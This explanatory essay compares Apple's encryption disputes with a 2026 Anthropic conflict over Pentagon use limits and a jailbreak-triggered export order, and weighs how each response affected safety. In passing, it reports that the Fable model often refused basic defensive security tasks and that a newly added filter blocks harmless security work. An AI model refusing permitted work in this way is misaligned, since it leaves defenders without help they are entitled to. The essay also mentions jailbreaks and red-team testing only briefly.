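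### Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that the county had issued to the husband as its employee. The county agreed to a search, but nobody alive knew the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple, under the All Writs Act, to provide software that would disable the erase function, remove the delays between passcode guesses and let the FBI enter guesses by computer. A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possibilities, so a computer could then have found it in well under an hour.

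Apple objected without defying the court. Pym had given it five business days to say whether the work would be unreasonably burdensome. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published an open letter that night, and on 25 February the company filed a motion to vacate, which asks a judge to cancel an order. Apple estimated that six to ten engineers would need two to four weeks to write the software. It argued that Congress had considered giving the government this kind of power but had not done so, and that forcing it to write code would violate the First Amendment. It also warned that the software would endanger everyone with an iPhone.

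The government answered that Apple could keep the software on its own premises, tie it to this one phone and destroy it afterwards. These limits reasonably addressed the fear of a leak but did little to address the fear of similar orders for other phones, because other prosecutors were waiting for the result. Manhattan's district attorney said his office alone had 175 locked Apple devices.

On 29 February another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, refused the government a similar order in a Brooklyn drug case. His decision did not bind Pym, but it helped Apple because the government had lost while asking Apple for less. The Brooklyn phone ran older software, so Apple could extract its data without building anything new, as it had done for investigators dozens of times.

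Pym never ruled on Apple's motion. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked her to postpone it because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way to unlock the phone. A week later the government reported that it had the data and no longer needed Apple. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the outside party was Azimuth Security, a small Australian firm, and that the FBI had paid it $900,000. In Brooklyn the government withdrew its appeal after someone supplied the passcode, so the legal dispute remained unresolved.

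Officials told Congress and the court that the FBI could not open the San Bernardino phone without Apple's help. The Justice Department's inspector general examined that claim in *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018). He found no evidence that the FBI already had a way in when its director testified, so the testimony was not false. But the FBI had not searched properly for a way in before it went to court.

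The bureau's technical division had two relevant units. One handled evidence from phones and computers in criminal cases, and the other used classified techniques to break into devices. Only days before the government applied for the order, the second unit's chief learned that colleagues needed help. He called his contractors, and one of them was about 90 percent of the way to a solution. That contractor demonstrated the method in mid-March.

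The inspector general also reported that the head of the FBI's evidence unit was frustrated when the case against Apple could no longer go ahead. A senior official had worried that the unit head did not want to find a technical solution because he hoped for a favourable court ruling. The inspector general blamed poor communication more than bad faith, but the episode is a good reason for a company to question a claim that only it can help. A lab can ask officials to state under oath which alternatives they tried and which of their own units they asked.

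Apple had two advantages that Anthropic lacked in June. The order gave Apple time to object, and nothing happened to the company while the judge considered its objections. The government also needed Apple to do new work, so nothing would change until someone forced the company to do it.

### Apple and Britain's secret notice

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators. If the company doesn't comply, the government can ask a court for an injunction. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a technical capability notice the month before.

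The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Normally Apple holds the keys to customers' backups and photos and can decrypt them when it receives a lawful demand. With the feature on, the keys for most data exist only on the customer's own devices, so Apple can't decrypt that data. According to the Post, Britain wanted access to encrypted material from users anywhere in the world. Computer Weekly reported that a later court filing, based on "assumed facts", suggested that the notice went beyond the optional feature to everything customers store on iCloud.

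Later that month Apple withdrew the feature from new users in Britain and said that existing users would have to turn it off. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes this as a choice between removing the feature and building a back door (EFF, 2025). The withdrawal protected everyone outside Britain, because Apple did not have to build a way around its own encryption. It did much less for British users, because without the feature Apple holds their keys and investigators can get their data with a warrant. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple effectively complied for British users.

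Apple also challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about state surveillance. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret and asked the judges not to list the hearing publicly. The judges refused, calling this "a truly extraordinary step" in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). In April 2025 they allowed publication of the parties' names and the bare fact of the claim.

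American politicians applied more pressure than the court did. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote of her "grave concern" that a foreign country might access Americans' data. President Trump compared the demand to something "you hear about with China". On 19 August 2025 the US announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, according to a timeline in Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. But by October the Home Office had reportedly issued a second notice, limited to British users.

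Apple brought a second case after its first ended. Liberty (2026), a British civil-liberties group with a related claim, said in August that the tribunal had notified it of the new complaint. Apple questions whether the Act can be used at all to regulate the security a company offers its customers. It also argues that the notice interferes with privacy more than necessary.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The Home Office had argued that confirmation would damage national security, but the judges replied that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. The judges also inferred that newspaper stories citing government sources had come from authorised briefings, according to the news digest *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability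 notice* (2026). If so, the government had briefed the press about an order that Apple was forbidden to mention.

The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and is due to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The notice's contents remain secret. As of 21 November, new users in Britain still could not turn the feature on, and Apple had set no deadline for existing users to turn it off. A government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep helping investigators as it had for years.

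Apple withdrew the feature in Britain 21 months ago, and there is still no ruling on the law. Withdrawal gave Apple time and limited the damage to one country. It also removed much of the government's reason to hurry, since the government already has most of what it wanted from new British users. A lab that withdraws a product during a dispute could face the same delay, so it should ask for a court timetable first.

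### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The strongest argument for resisting demands to weaken encryption is that they affect every user of a service. Lavabit protected all its traffic with five pairs of keys, so an order about one account required it to hand over keys that could be used to read all the others. The judge thought it reasonable to rely on the government to look only at its target. But customers can't tell whether someone has copied a key, and in some circumstances a thief could use a stolen key to read messages recorded earlier. EFF told the appeal judges that losing such a key was a "catastrophic security event", according to Courthouse News.

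Anthropic could not make Apple's argument about the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause. If it had signed, Claude would have behaved as before for a hospital or a programmer, and the two sides could have restored the limits in the next contract. Anthropic objected to what one customer might do. That argument is narrower than Apple's and depends more on trust in the customer, but it isn't necessarily weaker, since some of the harm would be permanent.

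A demand to retrain the model is much closer to the encryption cases. If a lab trains a version that almost never refuses, anyone who copies the weights gets a model without the usual safeguards, and the lab can't recall it. The government could answer as it did in 2016, by offering to keep the software in one secure place. How convincing that offer is depends on how many copies exist and who guards them. One copy on a classified network is a smaller risk than a weakness in every iPhone. But if a government wanted the lab to loosen the safeguards on its public model, the comparison with encryption would be nearly exact.

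Labs also find it harder to say that they can't comply. Apple designed Advanced Data Protection so that the company would hold no keys and could truthfully tell an investigator that it had nothing to give. A lab that hosts its model can read the prompts and change the filters. It could better protect users from surveillance by keeping less data, but then it would be worse at catching users who misuse the model to harm the public. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data to catch misuse, and a government can demand anything it stores.

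The US government's June order was meant to restrict a product, whereas all five demands sought customers' data. But its effects were a little like those of the British notice. In both cases a company withdrew something people used to protect themselves, and customers who had done nothing wrong went without it, though Apple could at least confine the loss to one country.

### When a company can't protest in public

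Anthropic publicly disclosed the June order on the evening it arrived. A company under a secrecy order can't do that. It can still object to the agency and the court, but it loses most of the other benefits of a protest. Customers can't sue, as Legion LegalTech did in June, if they don't know the order exists. Employees, journalists and other companies can't apply pressure, and the public can't give the company credit. Elizabeth Banker, who managed Yahoo's case inside the company, wrote that Yahoo fought with no expectation of publicity.

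The British rules go further by barring recipients of a notice from revealing it even to a foreign legislature, according to the *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) from FIPR, a British think tank on information policy. Five members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal asking that Apple be allowed to discuss the matter with them, but the judges replied that they had no power to grant this.

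Freedom-of-information requests don't reliably get around such secrecy. In February 2026, a year after news outlets around the world reported on the notice, Britain's information regulator ruled that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it held any information about the notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

A company under a secrecy order can still signal that it has received a government demand by withdrawing a feature or service. Apple could not explain why it was removing a security feature in one country, and Levison could not explain why he was closing a popular service, but in both cases observers could guess the reason. A lab can make that signal clearer by publishing, before any dispute, what its safeguards do and which customers they cover. Then, if it has to remove a safeguard without saying why, people can at least see what has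 gone.

The secrecy is also worth challenging separately and early. Apple was able to make the existence of its case public within about two months of the first press report, long before any ruling on the notice, though a leak had made that much easier. Yahoo had no such help, and its users waited six years to learn of its case. A lab that stores private chats could receive a surveillance directive much like Yahoo's, and the public would not know whether the lab had objected.

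## How each response has affected safety

Whether a company wins its dispute with a government does not determine whether the public is safer. Anthropic got its models back within three weeks in June, but people who defend software could not use them in the meantime. In February it lost its Pentagon business over two limits that other suppliers may not observe. The evidence on how either dispute affected safety is thin, and much of it comes from Anthropic or from companies that rely on its models.

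### What defenders lost in June

Two days into the shutdown, more than a hundred cyber and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, sent the administration a letter asking it to lift the order. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised what appears to be the same letter. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that it had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June.

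The signatories wanted the models back, and so soon after the order they could only predict harm. That prediction is also in tension with another of their arguments. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws compared with other models they used every day. If so, defenders could switch to one of those and lose little. A serious loss would mean that Anthropic's models could do something the others couldn't, which would give officials more reason to worry. Defenders probably lost a somewhat better tool, which slowed some of them down.

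Fable was a frustrating security tool anyway. On launch day, security workers were already joking about how often it refused basic defensive tasks.

Mythos was the bigger loss. Anthropic gives it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. By early June the first partners had used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026). Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan open-source code. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws from that scan with a preliminary rating of high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were high or critical.

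According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project had disclosed 1,596 flaws to software maintainers, who had fixed only 97. With about 1,500 known flaws waiting, a break of two or three weeks in finding new ones probably changed little. In a post for Luta Security, Katie Moussouris pointed out that defenders also use these models to write and test repairs, so losing the models slows the fixing too. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still available for that work, and maintainers have to review each repair themselves whichever model wrote it.

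The shutdown was also incomplete. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to roughly 200 organisations, and some of the early ones kept it throughout, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Defenders outside the United States probably fared worse, since the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all American. Helen Toner, who runs a security think tank at Georgetown University, complained in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* that the order cut off foreign governments just when allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence.

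Anthropic had warned on 2 June that many other companies would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Defenders therefore have about that long to repair their systems, and 19 days is roughly 5 to 10 percent of that time. Losing it matters, though less for anyone who could use another model. The classifier that Anthropic added to end the dispute may hinder defenders more in the long run, because it keeps interrupting ordinary debugging.

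### Whether the pause prevented misuse

The most relevant public evidence on misuse is a September report in which Anthropic (2026) described malicious operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams and state surveillance. Only one of them involved Fable or a Mythos-class model.

Fable was on public sale for three days before the shutdown and for two months of the reporting period afterward. If many attackers had been waiting to use it, some should have appeared in July or August. Their absence suggests that the pause prevented little misuse.

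But the improved classifier may have stopped them, in which case the dispute made people safer through the repair, not the pause. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it notices, and it had an interest in reassuring customers about Fable. So this is weak evidence, though the government has offered no public evidence that the order stopped any misuse.

The exception was a case of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities), according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). That fits a concern other than the jailbreak. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) reports that a single unnamed source told the news outlet Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that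 officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak, and that it blocks users inside China. But outsiders had got into the restricted model once before, in April, using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

Switching Mythos off would have interrupted anyone who was copying it in June, but they could have started again in July unless Anthropic had used the time to find and close their accounts. A pause prevents this kind of misuse only if the company fixes something while the model is off.

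### Whether testing has made later releases safer

Anthropic's promise of wider government testing could be the most valuable result of the June dispute. But agencies within the Commerce Department had already tested Fable and approved it for launch, according to people close to the matter cited in a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The department then restricted the model three days after it went on sale. Either the testers missed something important, in which case more testing would help, or their superiors overreacted to a minor finding, in which case it would not.

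Government tests can help make AI safer. Tests in 2025 exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers. The record since July is much less specific. Altman did not say whether any of OpenAI's changes to GPT-5.6 made it safer.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that withstood jailbreak attempts in FAR.AI's late July comparison, had both gone through government testing. That is encouraging, but the labs' own work could explain the result just as well. Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch, well before it made its new promises.

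Testing can also miss long-running problems. In August Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for chemical and biological threats had had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years by then, so the gap probably existed during some of their tests.

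The best evidence would be a list of the faults testers found before each release and the changes the lab made in response. The government is unlikely to publish this list soon, since it has refused to release even its testing framework.

### Whether refusal made the forbidden uses less likely

By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave it without AI for autonomous warfare or surveillance. Similarly, other companies continued the work on Project Maven after Google left.

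It is much harder to establish whether the department has used any model for either purpose. Anthropic caught the state surveillance operations described in its September report because it hosts the models involved and can inspect how people use them. It cannot see what happens on the Pentagon's own systems. OpenAI can monitor its classified service, but its cleared staff cannot freely publish what they see. Outsiders can therefore infer almost nothing about how the military uses these models from an absence of public reports.

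In June, more than three months after Hegseth announced the ban, US officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's most advanced models. During those months, Anthropic's refusal changed its relationship with the department more than it changed the technology the department used.

When the Pentagon does switch models, the effect on safety will depend on how good the replacement is, and it could differ between autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because Claude makes mistakes. If the Pentagon goes ahead with a less reliable model, that model will make more mistakes, and Anthropic's refusal will have made the weapons more dangerous. But a weaker model is also worse at piecing together people's lives, so a poor replacement would give Americans some protection from surveillance. Both effects will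 shrink as rival models catch up with Claude.

Anthropic's refusal probably helped bring about one improvement in another company's contract. Three days after the ban, OpenAI and the Pentagon added surveillance limits to their agreement. OpenAI says it had wanted such protection all along, but the two sides acted after public criticism, and there would have been much less of it if Anthropic had signed quietly. The improvement did not spread to Google, which accepted looser terms in April.

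The refusal had not led to a law against lethal autonomous weapons by July. It had not softened Pentagon policy either, since the department's May agreements followed the same principle as Hegseth's January memorandum.

The punishment for refusing also harmed safety. Four trade associations described the harm to the appeals court in Washington in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Some of their members used Claude to find and fix software flaws, and others used it to test their products' security. Some members would need at least six months to reach the same level of security with another model. The Pentagon had allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, but the associations said officials expected contractors to start within days or weeks.

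Contractors often can't tell which parts of a program Claude helped to write, so some would have to rebuild products they had already tested thoroughly. Rebuilding in a hurry can easily introduce new flaws. The associations represent companies that would pay for the rebuilding, and they did not say how many products were affected or point to a breach that followed. Their account of how contractors use Claude is believable, but the size of the harm is unknown.

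Anthropic's lawsuit in California reduced this harm outside Pentagon work, but it did nothing to prevent the two forbidden uses, because the department could still choose a supplier that allowed them.

### Whether labs have become less candid

Anthropic suffered in one dispute after its chief executive argued publicly for its limits, and in the other after Amazon reported the jailbreak to Anthropic and then raised it with officials. Another lab could reasonably decide to say less about its disagreements, and another researcher might hesitate to report a minor fault if the result could be a worldwide shutdown.

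Many people predicted that the government's actions would discourage openness and cooperation. In a brief quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 38 employees of major AI companies feared that the Pentagon's measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand how the technology could go wrong. The trade associations wrote that companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. After the June order, a legal expert who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a lab that distrusted the government's tests would volunteer for more.

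These predictions come from interested parties. The associations' members sell to the government, and many use Claude. The employees wanted to protect their own freedom to speak, although any who worked for Anthropic's rivals are more credible because they were arguing against their employers' commercial interest.

Export rules have unintentionally restricted security researchers before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among dozens of countries on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software". Moussouris, who later helped to renegotiate the rules, says the wording was so broad that it covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. Security rules can obstruct disclosure in this way, but the June order, unlike the Wassenaar rule, did not cover the act of sharing information.

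So far the labs have continued to speak publicly about risks. In the same August report that revealed the classifier gap, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also opened a programme through which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable. Researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other labs that have the same problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes this as much more open than usual, because most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Also in August, OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter on the danger that AI-enabled attacks pose to hospitals and water treatment plants.

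None of this rules out a chilling effect. Anthropic had just lost its best product over a jailbreak, so it had an unusually strong reason to show that it handles jailbreaks well, and the punishment may even have led it to disclose more. OpenAI's letter was a general warning, which is much easier to publish than a fault in its own newest model. Outsiders also can't count the problems that labs decide to hide.

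One small sign in the other direction is that Anthropic later kept a newer Claude model out of pre-release testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, whose testers had jailbroken Fable in June. Anthropic may have become warier of government testers, or the decision may have been unrelated to what happened in June.

Axios reported fears that labs would remove abilities that defenders rely on, to avoid what happened to Anthropic. Those fears have partly come true, because although Anthropic did not remove anything from Fable, the filter it added to satisfy the government blocks harmless security work more often.

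### The government's power to stop a release

The safety argument for obeying even a mistaken order starts from the premise that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, which Anthropic conceded in June. Officials had to use export controls to block a model that month. If a leading lab had ignored the export directive and escaped serious punishment, another lab could have done the same with a model that really was dangerous.

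Blocking a model unnecessarily can also do far less harm than failing to block a dangerous one. Even if the June order was unnecessary, it only deprived people of two models for less than three weeks. If officials fail to stop a dangerous model, criminals may use it for irreversible attacks, or a foreign intelligence service may steal a copy that nobody can recall.

This is a strong argument for obeying first, but a weaker one against suing afterwards. If a company obeys while it sues, the model stays off. The danger comes if the company wins on broad grounds. If a judge had accepted Legion LegalTech's argument that no export classification covers a model hosted in the cloud, officials would have had no obvious way to stop the next release until Congress wrote a new law. A narrower ruling, such as one requiring the department to give its reasons, would weaken officials' power much less and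 might lead them to use it better.

The main reply is that officials can themselves discredit the power by using it arbitrarily. They restricted Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's comparable ones. *Policy Pulse* pointed out that they published no technical threshold and that outsiders could see no way to appeal. The administration insisted that the order was unrelated to its earlier fights with Anthropic, but Hegseth then boasted on X that his department had already thrown the company "out of our building — forever" and that each day proved the decision right.

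Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be justified. But he wanted clear rules and consistent standards, and he questioned whether national security was the real motive in this case. Officials need people like Warner to defend future orders, including well-founded ones.

Export control is also a poor tool for this purpose. The June order barred foreigners from using the models but still allowed Americans, including criminals, to use them. A lab with nationality checks already in place could have obeyed the order and kept selling to Americans. So the government power that a lab preserves by obeying is less useful than it looks.

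The labs' conduct since June gives the reply only limited support. Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated more after the order, but OpenAI had begun talking to officials earlier, and both companies had good reason to be afraid. Fear may not restrain a company that expects to win in court or has already lost its government business.

The government could make its power more credible by publishing rules and employing people who can judge a model well. The June executive order called for a standing test of frontier models, which is an improvement on reacting to a phone call, but the test is classified and the framework that followed in August is secret. Secrecy makes a test harder to cheat, but it also prevents a lab from preparing for the standard or showing that officials misapplied it. By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute released its testing software in June, with more than 200 ready-made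 evaluations, for anyone to use. Axios also reported doubts about how much cyber expertise the U.S. administration had left after several White House departures and the sidelining of the main federal cybersecurity agency.

### Gains and costs by response

The last column rates how well the public evidence supports each effect. A poorly documented effect could still be large.

| Response | Likely safety gain | Likely safety cost | Quality of evidence |
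|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying a restriction under protest (Anthropic, June) | A stronger classifier; preserves the government's power to stop a release | Defenders lost their best tools for two to three weeks; more false alarms since | Fair on lost access; weak on misuse prevented |
| Agreeing to a request (OpenAI, June) | More government testing before general release | Most defenders waited 13 days for the model | Weak, because the test results are secret |
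| Refusing to loosen limits (Anthropic, February) | Probably helped to add surveillance limits to OpenAI's contract | Contractors had to replace a security tool; a less reliable substitute could make autonomous weapons more dangerous | Fair on contract terms; almost none on actual use |
| Suing (Anthropic, March) | Kept Claude available to civilian agencies and to contractors outside Pentagon work | A broad win against an export order could leave officials unable to stop a release | Good on access; the cost is hypothetical |
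| Withdrawing (Google, Project Maven) | Small, because other suppliers took over | Google lost its say in how the project used its technology | Fair, but from a single case |
| Speaking openly about risks and disagreements | Outsiders can find and report faults | Punishment may make other labs and researchers say less | Mostly predictions; disclosures since June point the other way |

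## Whether a private company should refuse an elected government

One Pentagon objection to Anthropic's limits on military use implies that even a wise limit is illegitimate if a company imposes it. In February, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that he wouldn't let one company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". He called that "not democratic", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026).

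### The case for deference

The argument runs as follows.

1. Decisions about war and national security belong to officials who answer to voters.
2. A supplier that can forbid lawful uses moves part of those decisions to executives nobody elected.
3. A supplier should therefore accept every lawful use or leave the business.

Nathan Leamer, who runs a nonprofit called Build American AI, made the fullest case against refusal in an opinion piece for The Washington Times (2026). He wrote that elected leaders and their appointees are responsible for the use of force: "They answer to voters. Private contractors do not." Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers in the Second World War without asking to review the target lists. The Pentagon also believes it should make the final decision on how AI is used, as it does with any weapon it buys, according to Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs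 Anthropic over safety policies*.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made this argument in an amicus brief. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, its chief legal affairs officer, O'Neill (2026), objected to leaving operational control to "a private permission structure". Michael claimed more bluntly that Amodei wanted "to try to personally control the US Military" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

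### What "lawful" covers

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that elected officials should decide when and how the country fights, but this principle covers less than Michael suggested. He defended the surveillance laws as having been "run through the democratic process", but on autonomous weapons he cited the department's own regulations. No law forbids the department to use lethal autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limit did not override a decision by Congress. Michael could answer that Congress chose to leave the matter to the department, though its members may just have failed to agree.

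Congress has legislated on surveillance, but not with this technology in mind. Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its AI, in remarks quoted by The Republic. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) argues that Congress has "abdicated its responsibility" to protect privacy by law. The digital-rights group sided with Anthropic in court, but it doesn't want a company and the military to settle these questions in private negotiations. The argument from accountability is strong when legislators considered a use and allowed it, but weak when the use is lawful only because they never thought about it.

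Officials can also exceed the law. Strover (2026), in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, recalls that the Bush administration tapped communications without warrants after the September 11 attacks. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses will usually have to accept government lawyers' view of what is lawful, because outsiders can't see classified work.

Soldiers are another check because they can refuse an illegal order. Salon (2026) quotes the argument that the military's constitutional protections rely on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders". With a fully autonomous weapon, an official at the top still answers to voters, but there is nobody further down who can object before the weapon fires.

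### Whether a use restriction is a veto

Declining to sell something for a particular purpose doesn't give the seller control over the buyer. Judge Rita Lin made this point in March when she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Hit With New Blow in Orwellian Court Battle*). Former senior national security officials argued in a brief, excerpted by the Society for the Rule of Law, that Anthropic may configure its product as it chooses and the Pentagon may refuse to buy it. Congress could also pass a law overriding a contract term, so such a term isn't a real veto.

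Leamer's comparison with Ford is also imperfect, because a B-24 did not choose its targets. A commander who used Claude to choose them would be relying on judgment that Anthropic had trained into the model. That gives Anthropic more responsibility for the result than Ford had, and also more influence over it, and this influence worried the Pentagon.

O'Neill's best reply is that Anthropic was not an ordinary seller. She argues that once a company is "materially intertwined with national-security operations", the government may treat a claimed veto as a supply-chain concern. The military couldn't just stop using Claude, which in February was the only AI model in use for its most sensitive work, according to Axios. A week after the ban, Fortune (2026) reported that the military was still using Anthropic's technology in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify potential targets quickly.

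This leverage was real, but it is a stronger reason for a supplier to leave carefully than to accept every use. A supplier that soldiers depend on should give long notice, keep the system running and help with the handover, as Anthropic offered to do. The two limits were also already in place when the department came to depend on Claude.

Michael reasonably objected that negotiating exceptions one at a time wouldn't work because he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. But a supplier can't foresee those uses either, which is a good reason not to agree to all of them in advance. An opinion piece at Fox News proposes that the government own its core military algorithms instead of leasing them. That would end the supplier's leverage, but it would also remove an outsider who might object to a bad use.

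Supporters of deference disagree about whether a company may stop doing business with the government. AFPI's Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". O'Neill says that a company that presents itself as indispensable cannot claim "the right to decide when the country may or may not use" its technology. Taken literally, that would also prevent a company from withdrawing, as would compelling supply under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to do. Forcing a company to supply the government is conscription rather than a dispute over the terms of a sale, and its supporters would need a clear law from Congress to justify it on democratic grounds.

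### What a maker knows and what it may judge

The most modest reason to let a company refuse is that it knows how its product fails. Fourteen scholars who filed a brief for Anthropic contrasted the state of military AI with the standard of "demonstrably safe AI" that the robotaxi company Waymo sets for its cars (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026).

A company can know its models' failure rate without knowing how many failures are acceptable in a war. Michael gave the example of a drone swarm approaching a base too fast for people to react. A commander there might reasonably prefer an unreliable defence to none, and that judgment belongs to the military. The reliability argument also supports only the limit on weapons, and only until the models improve.

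The theologians' own objection to autonomous weapons would not expire. Catholic teaching requires a person to judge whether each use of force is proportionate and spares civilians, and the theologians regard this judgment as practical wisdom, "not mere pattern matching". They oppose mass surveillance partly because it moves power from local communities to a remote authority. These are serious arguments, but a company has no special expertise in them. If it has a better claim than other citizens to act on them, it is because the government wants it to take part.

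### Civil disobedience and conscientious refusal

The philosopher John Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, distinguished two ways of disobeying a government on principle. Civil disobedience is "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or policy. People who practise it appeal to the majority's sense of justice and accept the penalty. Conscientious refusal is disobeying a direct order on grounds of conscience. Someone who refuses this way need not be trying to persuade anyone and may have religious reasons that the majority doesn't share.

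Rawls expects people to try legal means before civil disobedience. He doesn't require this of a soldier who receives an evil command, because the soldier would have to carry it out while he waited for an appeal.

By these definitions, Anthropic engaged in neither civil disobedience nor conscientious refusal in February, because declining a contract term is legal. Amodei wrote that he could not "in good conscience" agree, as a conscientious refuser would, but he also appealed to the public. The company would have faced Rawls's problem directly only if Hegseth had ordered it to supply Claude and it had disobeyed.

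Defying an order like the one in June would have been hard to justify. Rawls reserves civil disobedience mainly for clear violations of basic liberties. He would normally leave disputes that depend on statistics and expert judgment to the political process, because people struggle to set aside their own self-interest and struggle even more to convince others that they have done so. How dangerous a jailbreak is falls into that category, and Anthropic stood to lose a lot of money. It also had not gone to court. Rawls adds that a society's more favoured members owe more to its constitution because they can use the political system more easily. A company as rich as Anthropic is surely one of those members.

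Refusing to take part in killing is easier to defend. Rawls argues that a soldier may refuse an order if he reasonably believes it plainly violates the moral rules of war, because his duty not to become "the agent of grave injustice" outweighs his duty to obey. Rawls also defends a "contingent pacifism", whose followers accept that a war could be just but refuse to fight under present conditions. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is similar because it applies only to current models.

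The word "plainly" is hard to apply to Anthropic's refusal. The soldier knows what he has been told to do, but Anthropic refused a whole category of uses in advance, and some of them, such as shooting down unmanned drones over a base, might not violate any moral rule.

### Whether a company has a conscience

Ripken's *Corporate Civil Disobedience* (2024) argues that a company can draw attention to an injustice and provoke debate as well as a person can. But according to *Corporate Disobedience* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018), governments charter companies only for lawful purposes, and directors who knowingly break the law lose the protection that courts normally give to business decisions.

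*Corporate civil disobedience* (2025), an article in *Philosophy & Social Criticism*, questions whether companies should engage in civil disobedience. In most large companies, a few managers would decide to break the law, while employees and most shareholders would have no say. These companies already have far more political influence than ordinary citizens. The article allows them more room to disobey when democracy itself is under attack. That exception is easy to abuse, because any company that dislikes an order can persuade itself that democracy is in danger.

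A company's refusal carries more moral weight if the people who would do the work also object on grounds of conscience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Anthropic's employees supported its stance. It also noted that the stance could help the company recruit idealistic engineers before it sold shares to the public, so the company had some self-interested reason to refuse as well as a moral one.

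American law protects some companies that object on grounds of conscience. May (2026), in *Conscientious Objection and Anthropic*, argues that Anthropic could claim protection under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which limits the government's power to burden religious practice. In 2014 the Supreme Court applied the Act to Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops whose owners objected to paying for contraceptive coverage. In an earlier case, the Court had accepted that a Jehovah's Witness had a religious objection when he left his factory job rather than make tank turrets. During the draft, courts were unsympathetic to people who objected only to particular wars, but May thinks this would not defeat a claim under the Act.

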